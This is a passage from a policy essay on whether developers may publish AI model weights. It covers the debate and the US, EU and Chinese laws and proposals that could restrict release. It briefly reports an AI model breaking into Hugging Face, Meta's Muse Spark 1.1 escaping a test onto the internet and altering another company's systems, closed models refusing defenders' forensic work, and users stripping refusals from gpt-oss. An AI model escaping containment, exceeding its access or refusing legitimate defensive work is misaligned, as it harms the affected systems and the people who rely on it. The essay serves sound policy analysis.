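Zuckerberg's central argument is about power. In his 2026 essay, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and that this person wins in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity. One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

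Zuckerberg's lawyer analogy works best where both sides need the same ability. Opposing lawyers both have to persuade the same judge, and finding a software flaw helps both attackers who want to exploit it and defenders who want to fix it. In biology, knowing how to make a virus spread does not give anyone a vaccine, so an attacker and a defender with the same model may be very unequal. Zuckerberg answers that governments and other defenders will have more computing power, and sometimes better models, than criminals. But large companies will also have far more computing power than ordinary people, so publishing weights equalises power less than his analogy suggests.

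In a related criticism, Scott (2026) points out that an organisation that downloads a model no longer depends on its developer but still needs chips, which mostly come from Nvidia, and often a cloud service from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All four companies signed the main industry letter in favour of open weights. Zuckerberg's argument also supports wide access more directly than it supports publication, since Meta could give everyone a free agent while keeping the weights secret, and largely plans to do so.

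That industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared a week after Kimi K3's launch, while Washington was considering restrictions. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response because closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They add that open models lower prices and let customers keep control of their data.

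Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed the letter, including OpenAI, which joined late, but not Anthropic. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers. OpenAI's interests are mixed, because it sells closed models and publishes weaker ones. Two days before the letter, Axios had described OpenAI as joining Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open models, although OpenAI's spokesperson also said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness".

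The letter's economic argument is persuasive, but it does not require anyone to publish the most capable models. The signatories themselves recommend saving those for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised models for everything else. A factory can sort invoices cheaply with a model that is useless for making weapons. However, the signatories also warn against "premature restrictions" on open models in general. There would be much less disagreement if one side were talking only about models like the factory's and the other only about the most dangerous ones.

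An AI Frontiers essay argues for publishing the weights of the most capable models. If every business comes to depend on models that a few companies control, it argues, those companies will be able to charge rent on most of the economy, which it calls "digital feudalism". The essay also cites inspection, privacy and adaptation as reasons to publish. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 altered versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, though these counts do not show how many were useful.

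The essay concedes that training such models is extremely expensive, and that perhaps only firms with another lucrative business will give them away, possibly just for a while. This is strategic forfeiture again, and it weakens the argument, because a public that relies on Meta's generosity to prevent a monopoly depends on Meta's business plan. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more moderately that the United States needs both open and closed models and should avoid rules that favour closed ones.

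Researchers have a less commercial stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely. Controlled access could meet some of this need, but a developer could refuse it to a critic.

The best evidence that openness helps defenders comes from Hugging Face. When its staff investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, they first tried commercial closed models, which refused to process the attack commands. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* says they finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so stolen passwords and other sensitive data never left the company. Coin Center campaigns for cryptocurrency and has a general interest in keeping governments from controlling published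 software.

This is a single case, and part of the problem was that the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. A developer could give verified security teams a version that does not refuse, although those teams would have to send it their data. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of ordinary devices, while a small local model could check them for signs of an attack. That is a good argument for publishing defensive tools, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the models that are best at attacking.

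### Whether open weights discourage investment

Ball has a different objection to open weights, which does not depend on misuse. In posts on X on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, he called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. Chizhik (2026) explains the reasoning in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. Developers spend billions of dollars training a new model because they expect to sell access to it. If a free model soon does nearly as well, they cannot charge enough to recover the cost, and investors will not pay for the next one. Ball thinks that eventually only governments might pay, a situation he called "full AI communism".

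Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a free equivalent appears. A developer with a seven-month lead makes a $2 billion profit, while one with a four-month lead loses $1 billion. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models at hacking by four to seven months, so a change in lead of this size is realistic, although the dollar figures are invented.

Ball heads strategic futures at OpenAI, whose revenue depends on such leads. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new brand of taco. Sweeney's comparison is a reason to check Ball's argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

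Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that progress also includes putting AI to use. A town government that could never afford a leading closed model may be able to run an open one. Ball agreed that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones, but maintained that they slow the development of better models in the long run.

Stout and Coin Center both answer by pointing to Linux. A free operating system did not destroy the software industry, because companies found other things to sell, such as cloud services and applications. Ball objects that the leading AI models, unlike ordinary software, need enormous amounts of capital. Coin Center replies that the internet also needed enormous capital for cables and data centres, although its protocols were free.

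Ball has the stronger argument here. The owner of a cable can charge people to use it, and the free part of the internet was relatively cheap to design. With open weights, the expensive part is given away. A chip maker or cloud company could still pay for training to sell more of its own products, as IBM paid for work on Linux. But a published model would also help its competitors sell their products, so each company would prefer that another one paid.

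Ball can believe both that the best models are very valuable and that free ones will destroy the incentive to build them, although Stout also objects that these beliefs conflict. A new model may be worth far more to its users than its developer can collect in a few months, in which case investors will put in too little.

Ball's prediction is uncertain, and one of his own observations counts against it. He pointed out that K3 uses a lot of tokens to finish a task, so it may cost more to run than its price per token suggests. The more it costs to run, the less it threatens closed developers' sales. Chizhik cites OpenRouter figures showing that Chinese open-weight models handled about 61 percent of the marketplace's tokens in spring 2026, but OpenRouter's customers choose among many models and probably care more about price than most companies do.

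Even if Ball is right about revenue, lost revenue alone is not a loss to the public. When a customer saves $1 million by switching from a closed model to a free one, the customer's savings offset the developer's loss. The public loses only if the lower revenue prevents someone from building a model that would have been worth its cost.

People also disagree about whether slower progress would be bad. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They did not propose publishing weights to slow progress, and that would be a strange way to do it, since it would spread existing capabilities to everyone while delaying new ones. But people who share their concern could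 count part of the slowdown that Ball fears as a benefit.

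## Which existing laws reach a voluntary release

Since private rights cannot reliably stop a harmful release, any dependable restraint must come from public law. The test for each law is whether it could stop a developer from publishing its own weights in December 2026. American law mostly could not. The European Union has the strongest power now in force, although regulators would struggle to use it in time. China has drafted export controls that might require permission for some open releases.

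### The American exclusion for published technology

Export controls might seem to cover a voluntary release, because posting a weights file on a public website makes it available in nearly every country at once. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, require licences for sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad.

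The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not cover a voluntary release. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and therefore not subject to the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include material available in open libraries, at conferences that the interested public can attend, and on websites that anyone can visit.

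The exclusion makes sense for information that is already public, since there is little point in requiring a licence to export what foreign engineers can already read. But it also covers the act of making information public. If BIS controlled a type of model, a developer would need a licence to email the weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, but apparently not to post them online for anyone, including that laboratory, to download.

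A developer's licence terms can affect whether its weights count as published and are therefore exempt from export control. OpenAI's gpt-oss clearly counts as published, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone pass the model on. Llama 4 is a harder case, because Meta gives people in the EU no rights to its multimodal models. A release is more clearly exempt when the owner waives more of its rights.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally exclude published material, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has made exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, and so do files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception shows that regulators can keep control of a dangerous file even when its owner wants to post it. No such exception covers model weights. Free-speech law might limit one, though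 *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights are speech.

### A control that left open weights out

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided to wait. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits, for example by requiring a licence before release.

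NTIA also wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period because publication can't be undone. AISI estimated that in mid-2026 the runway for hacking was about four to seven months, less time than most governments need to write a regulation.

The Biden administration imposed the first export controls on model weights in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. But the rule's control on weights covered only closed models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that a developer would have needed a licence to export the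 weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. BIS believed that no existing model had reached that level.

The control did not apply to published weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected as machine-written, BIS's reason was that the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The post's account agrees with the White House's. The word "currently" left room for a later change of policy.

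Each open release could also have exempted more closed models from the control. According to WilmerHale, the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt. BIS reasoned that an adversary would not bother to steal a weaker closed model. But training computation is only a rough guide to ability, and a closed model trained with less of it could be much better at designing a virus than the published one.

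*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms that the government never enforced the rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it and formally did so on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that also restricted Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the rescission left the underlying authority, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in place, so BIS could write a new control on weights.

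### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used that authority against two closed models in 2026. On 12 June it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic ran both models on its own servers and did not send customers the weights, so the department was reading "export" broadly to include a foreigner's access to a hosted model.

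Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the department had cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. They describe the order as the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips.

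The ban was short. The department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July, when Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, so foreign access to that model had also resumed at least in part. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that the administration had meanwhile extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

If Anthropic had responded to the letter by posting Fable 5's weights on Hugging Face, the exclusion for published material would probably have put them outside the EAR. A user in Paris whom the letter barred from using Fable could then have downloaded and run the model.

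It is less clear whether the upload itself would have broken the law. Prosecutors could argue that the weights were still under control when Anthropic sent them to a public server. Anthropic could reply that the regulation lists posting on a public website as an example of publishing. Few companies would want to be the test case, so a letter that arrived before the upload might well deter a release without clearly forbidding it.

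Such a letter is the closest thing American law has to a power to stop a particular release. To send one, officials would have to know the release was coming and object to it. They had plenty of notice of Muse Spark Open, which Meta announced in August and published in October.

The letter to Anthropic also gave customers a reason to prefer open weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the ban. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the letter could have influenced only the release date and the advertising. Still, a foreign hospital that watched Anthropic switch off its best models would have good reason to want a copy on its own computers.

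### The federal review of frontier models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of the most capable new models. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a voluntary 30-day check of a model's hacking abilities before release. The White House finished the framework around the start of August but did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

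The US framework for reviewing frontier AI models reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports an exemption for open-weight models made by American companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption covers Chinese models too, and attributes it partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and an association of small technology companies.

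If these reports are right, a developer can take a model out of the review by deciding to publish it, even though publication cannot be reversed. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test that an outside testing company had misconfigured, and then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August and announced within days that it would publish version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from review merely because Meta planned to give it away.

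The reports of the exemption all date from August. Because the framework is private, outsiders cannot confirm that the exemption still applied when Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, or that it applies now. Even without the exemption, Meta could have declined to take part. MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls. That threat is serious for a company that sells access to a hosted model, as Anthropic discovered, but less serious for a company about to publish its weights.

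### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers open-weight releases because it defines deploying a model to include making it available to others for use, modification or copying. The law applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day it releases a new frontier model. The summary can be part of a model card, like the one Meta published with Muse Spark Open. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

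None of these duties stops a developer from publishing a model that its own assessment shows to be dangerous. The law distinguishes theft from voluntary release, as trade-secret law does. A developer's framework must describe how it protects *unreleased* weights from unauthorised transfer, which does not include a transfer the developer approves.

However, SB 53 makes a company's safety framework partly enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework not to publish any model it rates as high risk, and then published one, California's attorney general could sue. The attorney general did not have this power when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025.

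The penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company that counts as large. A developer can also avoid the penalty by changing its framework before the release. The law gives the company 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the company could weaken its threshold, upload the model and then explain the change, provided that it did not mislead the public about the risk. The embarrassment of doing this might deter some companies more than the fine.

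The threshold of 10^26 operations may also miss important open-weight models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per word fragment for each weight the model uses at a time. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights at a time, so Meta would have needed about 400 trillion word fragments to reach the threshold, roughly 25 times as many as it used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Later reinforcement learning also counts and can be extensive, so the total may still exceed 10^26, but it's far from certain that SB 53 treats Muse Spark Open as a frontier model.

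New York came closer to a ban. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and its definition of deployment covered publishing weights. A court could have used that prohibition to stop an owner from releasing its own model.

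Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's. Developers had fairly objected that nobody could know in advance what a court would find unreasonable, but the final law leaves the decision to publish with them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

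Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a company had tested its models carelessly, but a yearly audit can easily come months after a release, when the weights are already on other people's computers.

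### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a power that the American laws lack. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, including as a free download if the developer offers it as part of a commercial activity.

The Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, information about the model's architecture and instructions for its use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

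*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) criticised the phrase "free and open-source" as ambiguous. If it required developers to release their training data, Llama and DeepSeek would both lose the exemption, while a looser reading might let risky models escape scrutiny. The European Commission settled much of this in guidelines of July 2025. A licence does not qualify if it restricts commercial use or makes very large users ask for separate permission. Llama's 700-million-user clause therefore disqualifies it, but DeepSeek's MIT licence contains neither restriction.

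The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", so the worry about risky models is also weaker than it looks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would pass this level after training on about 40 trillion fragments of text, which is plausible for a model of its kind. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A small model good only at virology might escape both tests, since it might not count as general-purpose.

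Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by simulated attack), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The duty to mitigate could rule out some releases. If a model is safe only because of filters on its developer's servers, publishing the weights removes that protection, and the developer would have to show that something else made up for it.

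*Mitigating Cyber Risk* objects that duties of this kind favour closed models, because developers of open models cannot see or control what users do with them. That is true, and it is a drawback when the model is harmless. But when a model could help someone start an epidemic, the developer's lack of control is a good reason for the law to treat publication differently.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with these duties. Its signatories promise to release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

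Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the fine could reach €6 billion, thousands of times the maximum penalty for a violation in California.

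The power to restrict a model is much more useful before publication than after, because a recall cannot retrieve files that people have already downloaded. To act in time, the Commission would need to know that a release was coming, examine the model and reach a decision.

Meta's announcement in August gave the Commission about nine weeks before the weights of version 1.2 came out. That might have been enough for an urgent case, particularly if the Commission had already studied an earlier version. A developer that publishes its best model with no warning, or within days of launching it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, leaves the Commission almost no time.

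The Act also has a geographical gap. A developer that feared the Commission could exclude EU users from its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4's multimodal models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU has not put its model on the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the developer's duties. The exclusion would not keep the file out of Europe, just as it did not with Llama 4.

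### China's draft export controls

China already requires approval for some AI products, mainly services. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every public-facing AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Moonshot needs this approval to offer its Kimi chatbot in China. The rules are a poor fit for a weights file on a foreign website, because posting a file differs from running a service for the Chinese public.

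On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of it through a website, app or API. The United States did almost the reverse in June, when it restricted foreigners' access to models on Anthropic's servers. American rules would probably have let foreigners download the same models if Anthropic had published the weights.

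The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, so the weights of Kimi K3 should be unaffected. New open-source exports would still need a licence, though the licensing would be simplified. This implies that a Chinese developer would need the ministry's permission before it first published a model on the list. The American exclusion gives BIS no comparable opportunity to refuse, because the developer takes the weights outside the EAR by publishing them.

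How much this would restrain Moonshot depends on the final list and on what the ministry wants. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, and it expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. It might approve nearly every open release, since these have won Chinese companies many foreign users. It might also refuse to approve a model because it is commercially valuable, even if it is safe. *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, from the American think tank CNAS, examines what tighter limits would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

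According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until the final list takes effect. If the ministry counts an upload as an export, it will at least learn of releases before they happen.

The table compares these laws and policies as they stood in early December 2026.

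| Law or policy | Does it cover open weights? | What it demands | Can it forbid publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export regulations | Not once the weights count as published | Nothing for published weights | Not in general; a letter to one company before the upload is untested |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | No, it exempted them | A licence to export the most advanced closed weights | No |
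| US federal review | Reportedly not | A voluntary check before release | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | A safety framework, a risk summary at release and incident reports | No, but it can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, on similar terms | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No; amendments removed the ban |
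| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Presumably, on similar terms | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fewer duties unless the model has systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models | Yes, on the EU market |
| China's draft export controls | Apparently, at the first release of a listed technology | A simplified licence | Probably, if the ministry adopts them |

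## Proposals to limit the owner's freedom to publish

No American law in force in December 2026 clearly lets officials stop a developer from publishing its own weights. Several proposals would give them that power, others would make publication more costly or difficult, and one would reward developers for publishing.

### A licence to publish

The most direct proposal would require developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model's weights openly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a general version and compares it to how American agencies certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. The developer would submit evidence that its model was safe, and an agency would decide whether to allow the release. Mark and Scher would apply this to training and API access too, but a narrower law could cover only the publication of models above a capability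 threshold. They expect courts to require a new act of Congress, because agencies are not allowed to settle questions of great economic importance under vague general powers.

The evidence could resemble OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, except that the agency would set the pass mark and could repeat the tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests how to set one. Within six months, federal security, health and standards agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels with required safeguards for each, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. They would probably hear of a planned release well before the upload.

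California's legislature passed a lighter version in 2024, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* explains that a developer would have had to certify that it had reasonably ruled out extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons that cause mass casualties. Otherwise, it would have had to take precautions that are probably impossible once the weights are public. Certification would have been quicker than waiting for a licence, but the developer would have made the first judgment about the model's hazards.

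Speed is a serious problem for any licensing agency, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. If the agency takes six months to assess a model, a foreign company may publish an equivalent in the meantime, but if it decides in two weeks, it has to rely on whatever tests are ready. A model may also become more dangerous after it passes, and revoking the licence would not retrieve copies already published. Officials could also abuse their power, and vague standards would make it easy to favour a company that the president liked.

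### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, senators were drafting a bill that would create something close to a licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and had published no text by mid-September.

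The draft would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. That list could be wrong for open weights because it omits Meta, which published the most capable American open-weight model a month later. A threshold based on dangerous capability would work better than one that covers only the best current models.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act would leave more of the decision to developers. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that includes their risk thresholds and how they decide on deployment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these frameworks. The requirements might include conditions for open releases, but nothing in the summary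 guarantees this. Under the bill's text, *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed private organisations would assess the frameworks of the largest developers. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office responsible for all this is created by a single line in the bill's definitions, which is a weak basis for so much work.

A third bill would do almost nothing about open weights. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. OpenAI could shut down a model on its own servers, but Meta could not shut down copies of Muse Spark Open on other people's computers unless the law also required a way to disable them. Even then, a user with the weights could probably remove it.

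Legislators were still proposing new laws in late November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another plan, which was still an outline rather than a bill. Congress is also considering legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

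### The Invention Secrecy Act

American intellectual-property law already has one rule that can forbid owners to disclose what they own. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent a power that Congress first granted during the First World War. The Patent Office screens patent applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An inventor who knowingly disobeys can lose any right to the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

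In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it annually for as long as it thinks the national interest requires. The Commissioner can lift the order once the agency reports that disclosure would no longer be harmful. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained orders against George Davida, a computer scientist who had designed a cipher device, and against the inventors of a voice scrambler. Both orders ended within months, after the inventors protested publicly.

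About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Many cover inventions that the government paid for, so the total overstates how often the government silences private inventors. Still, the total is some evidence that agencies find it easier to renew an order than to let it lapse.

The Act shows that Congress can attach a duty of secrecy to intellectual property, and that the owner cannot waive this duty. But the government can issue an order under the Act only if the inventor applies for a patent. A developer can publish its weights without applying for one, and a file of numbers is probably not patentable anyway.

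Officials can also review patent applications before publication more easily than they could review model weights. The Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, which gives officials plenty of time to read it, whereas a developer can upload weights on the day it finishes testing them. Officials can judge an application by reading it, because the law requires applicants to explain how to make and use the invention, but they cannot learn what a model can do by reading its weights.

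Congress could require developers to submit any model above a set threshold before publishing it, and let an agency block publication with an order that expires after a year unless the agency justifies a renewal. An expiry date makes sense because a capability that is rare when the order is issued may be widely available a year later. The government would probably owe less compensation than under a law that forces a company to reveal its secrets. The developer would keep its weights secret and could still sell access to the model, and it would struggle to prove large losses on something it had planned to give away.

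### Release in stages

Under a licensing scheme, a developer either may publish a model or may not. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants more options in between. Its paper *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they have shown to be safe. Most models could stay freely downloadable. Those above a risk threshold would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, as with medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with these models in a sandbox, an isolated system that would not let them copy the weights.

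AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and developers would apply them before each release. The evidence would include a safety case, a structured argument that a model meets a defined standard. Özcan and colleagues would eventually like formal international standards, but they think setting them is too slow a process to wait for. They acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications.

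*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same three researchers, objects that the decision to publish now depends only on the developer's judgment. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, users made hundreds of versions that no longer refused requests. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Common standards would at least let outsiders see which developers had skipped the tests.

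The leak of the first LLaMA showed the weakness of restricted downloads. Better vetting and confidentiality agreements would reduce the risk, but a single careless or dishonest recipient could still leak the weights. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox is therefore much safer than a download, but it gives researchers less freedom and the developer has to pay for the computers and monitoring.

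Developers could also release a model in stages over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, so it could look for misuse before publishing the largest. This gives defenders a chance to prepare, but only if someone is willing to cancel the next stage. As long as the scheme is voluntary, that decision also belongs to the developer. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

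### Liability for misuse

Under a liability rule, the developer could publish any model but would have to pay for foreseeable misuse. A court would decide liability after the harm occurred. Victims would have to show that the developer should have expected this kind of misuse, that the attacker used the developer's model, and that the model made a difference. A company's own safety report could be strong evidence. If Meta published a model that it had rated as high risk for biological weapons, it would struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseen. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

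Evidence of this kind can hurt a developer, so a badly written rule might lead companies to test less. A court can avoid that by asking what a careful developer would have discovered.

It would be harder to prove which model the attacker used, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer. If the attacker could have done the same with Kimi K3, Meta could argue that Muse Spark Open made no difference. This defence becomes easier for every owner as more of them publish similar models.

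Even a successful lawsuit recovers only what the developer has, which is why the company in the earlier example published despite a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose the law also made it buy $100 billion of insurance before publishing. A fair premium would be at least $1 billion, which would cut the company's expected gain from publishing from $1.9 billion to at most $0.9 billion. The company would then keep the weights closed, because it could earn $1 billion that way.

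Compulsory insurance would make liability restrain owners before release, because insurers would decide which models were too risky to cover. But insurers have very little data on AI disasters, so they may refuse to cover even fairly safe models. Full liability could also lead owners to withhold some models that the public would be better off having.

R Street's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* takes a partly opposite approach and recommends liability shields that depend on a model's risk. A small developer could then publish a harmless translation model without fearing a lawsuit over an unusual use of it. Such shields are compatible with strict liability for the most dangerous models, as long as someone other than the developer assigns the risk levels.

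### Duties on hosts

Most people get open weights from a few large websites, or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. A law could regulate these companies. For example, it could require a website to hold a very large model for 30 days before making it public, while an agency reviewed the developer's test results, and require hosts to remove weights that the agency had listed as dangerous. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have given one new office oversight of advanced models, chips and the companies that rent out computing power.

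The agency would need to justify each listing with tests, and the host would mostly have to recognise the file. Hosts can easily recognise an exact copy automatically because it has the same digital fingerprint. A fine-tuned version has a different fingerprint, and a user can change the fingerprint without making the model less capable. Hosts that faced large fines might also remove far more than necessary, including harmless models.

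A waiting period is more promising than a takedown because it applies before anyone has a copy. But a developer could avoid it by using BitTorrent or a website abroad, so the law would have to bind the developer as well as the host.

Khawam argues that once a model's weights are published, export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is a company that runs a very large model, such as Kimi K3, for paying customers, because it can check who they are and watch for attacks, much as the developer of a closed model does. Requiring this would not cover anyone with enough hardware to run the model at home.

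### A safe harbour for publishing

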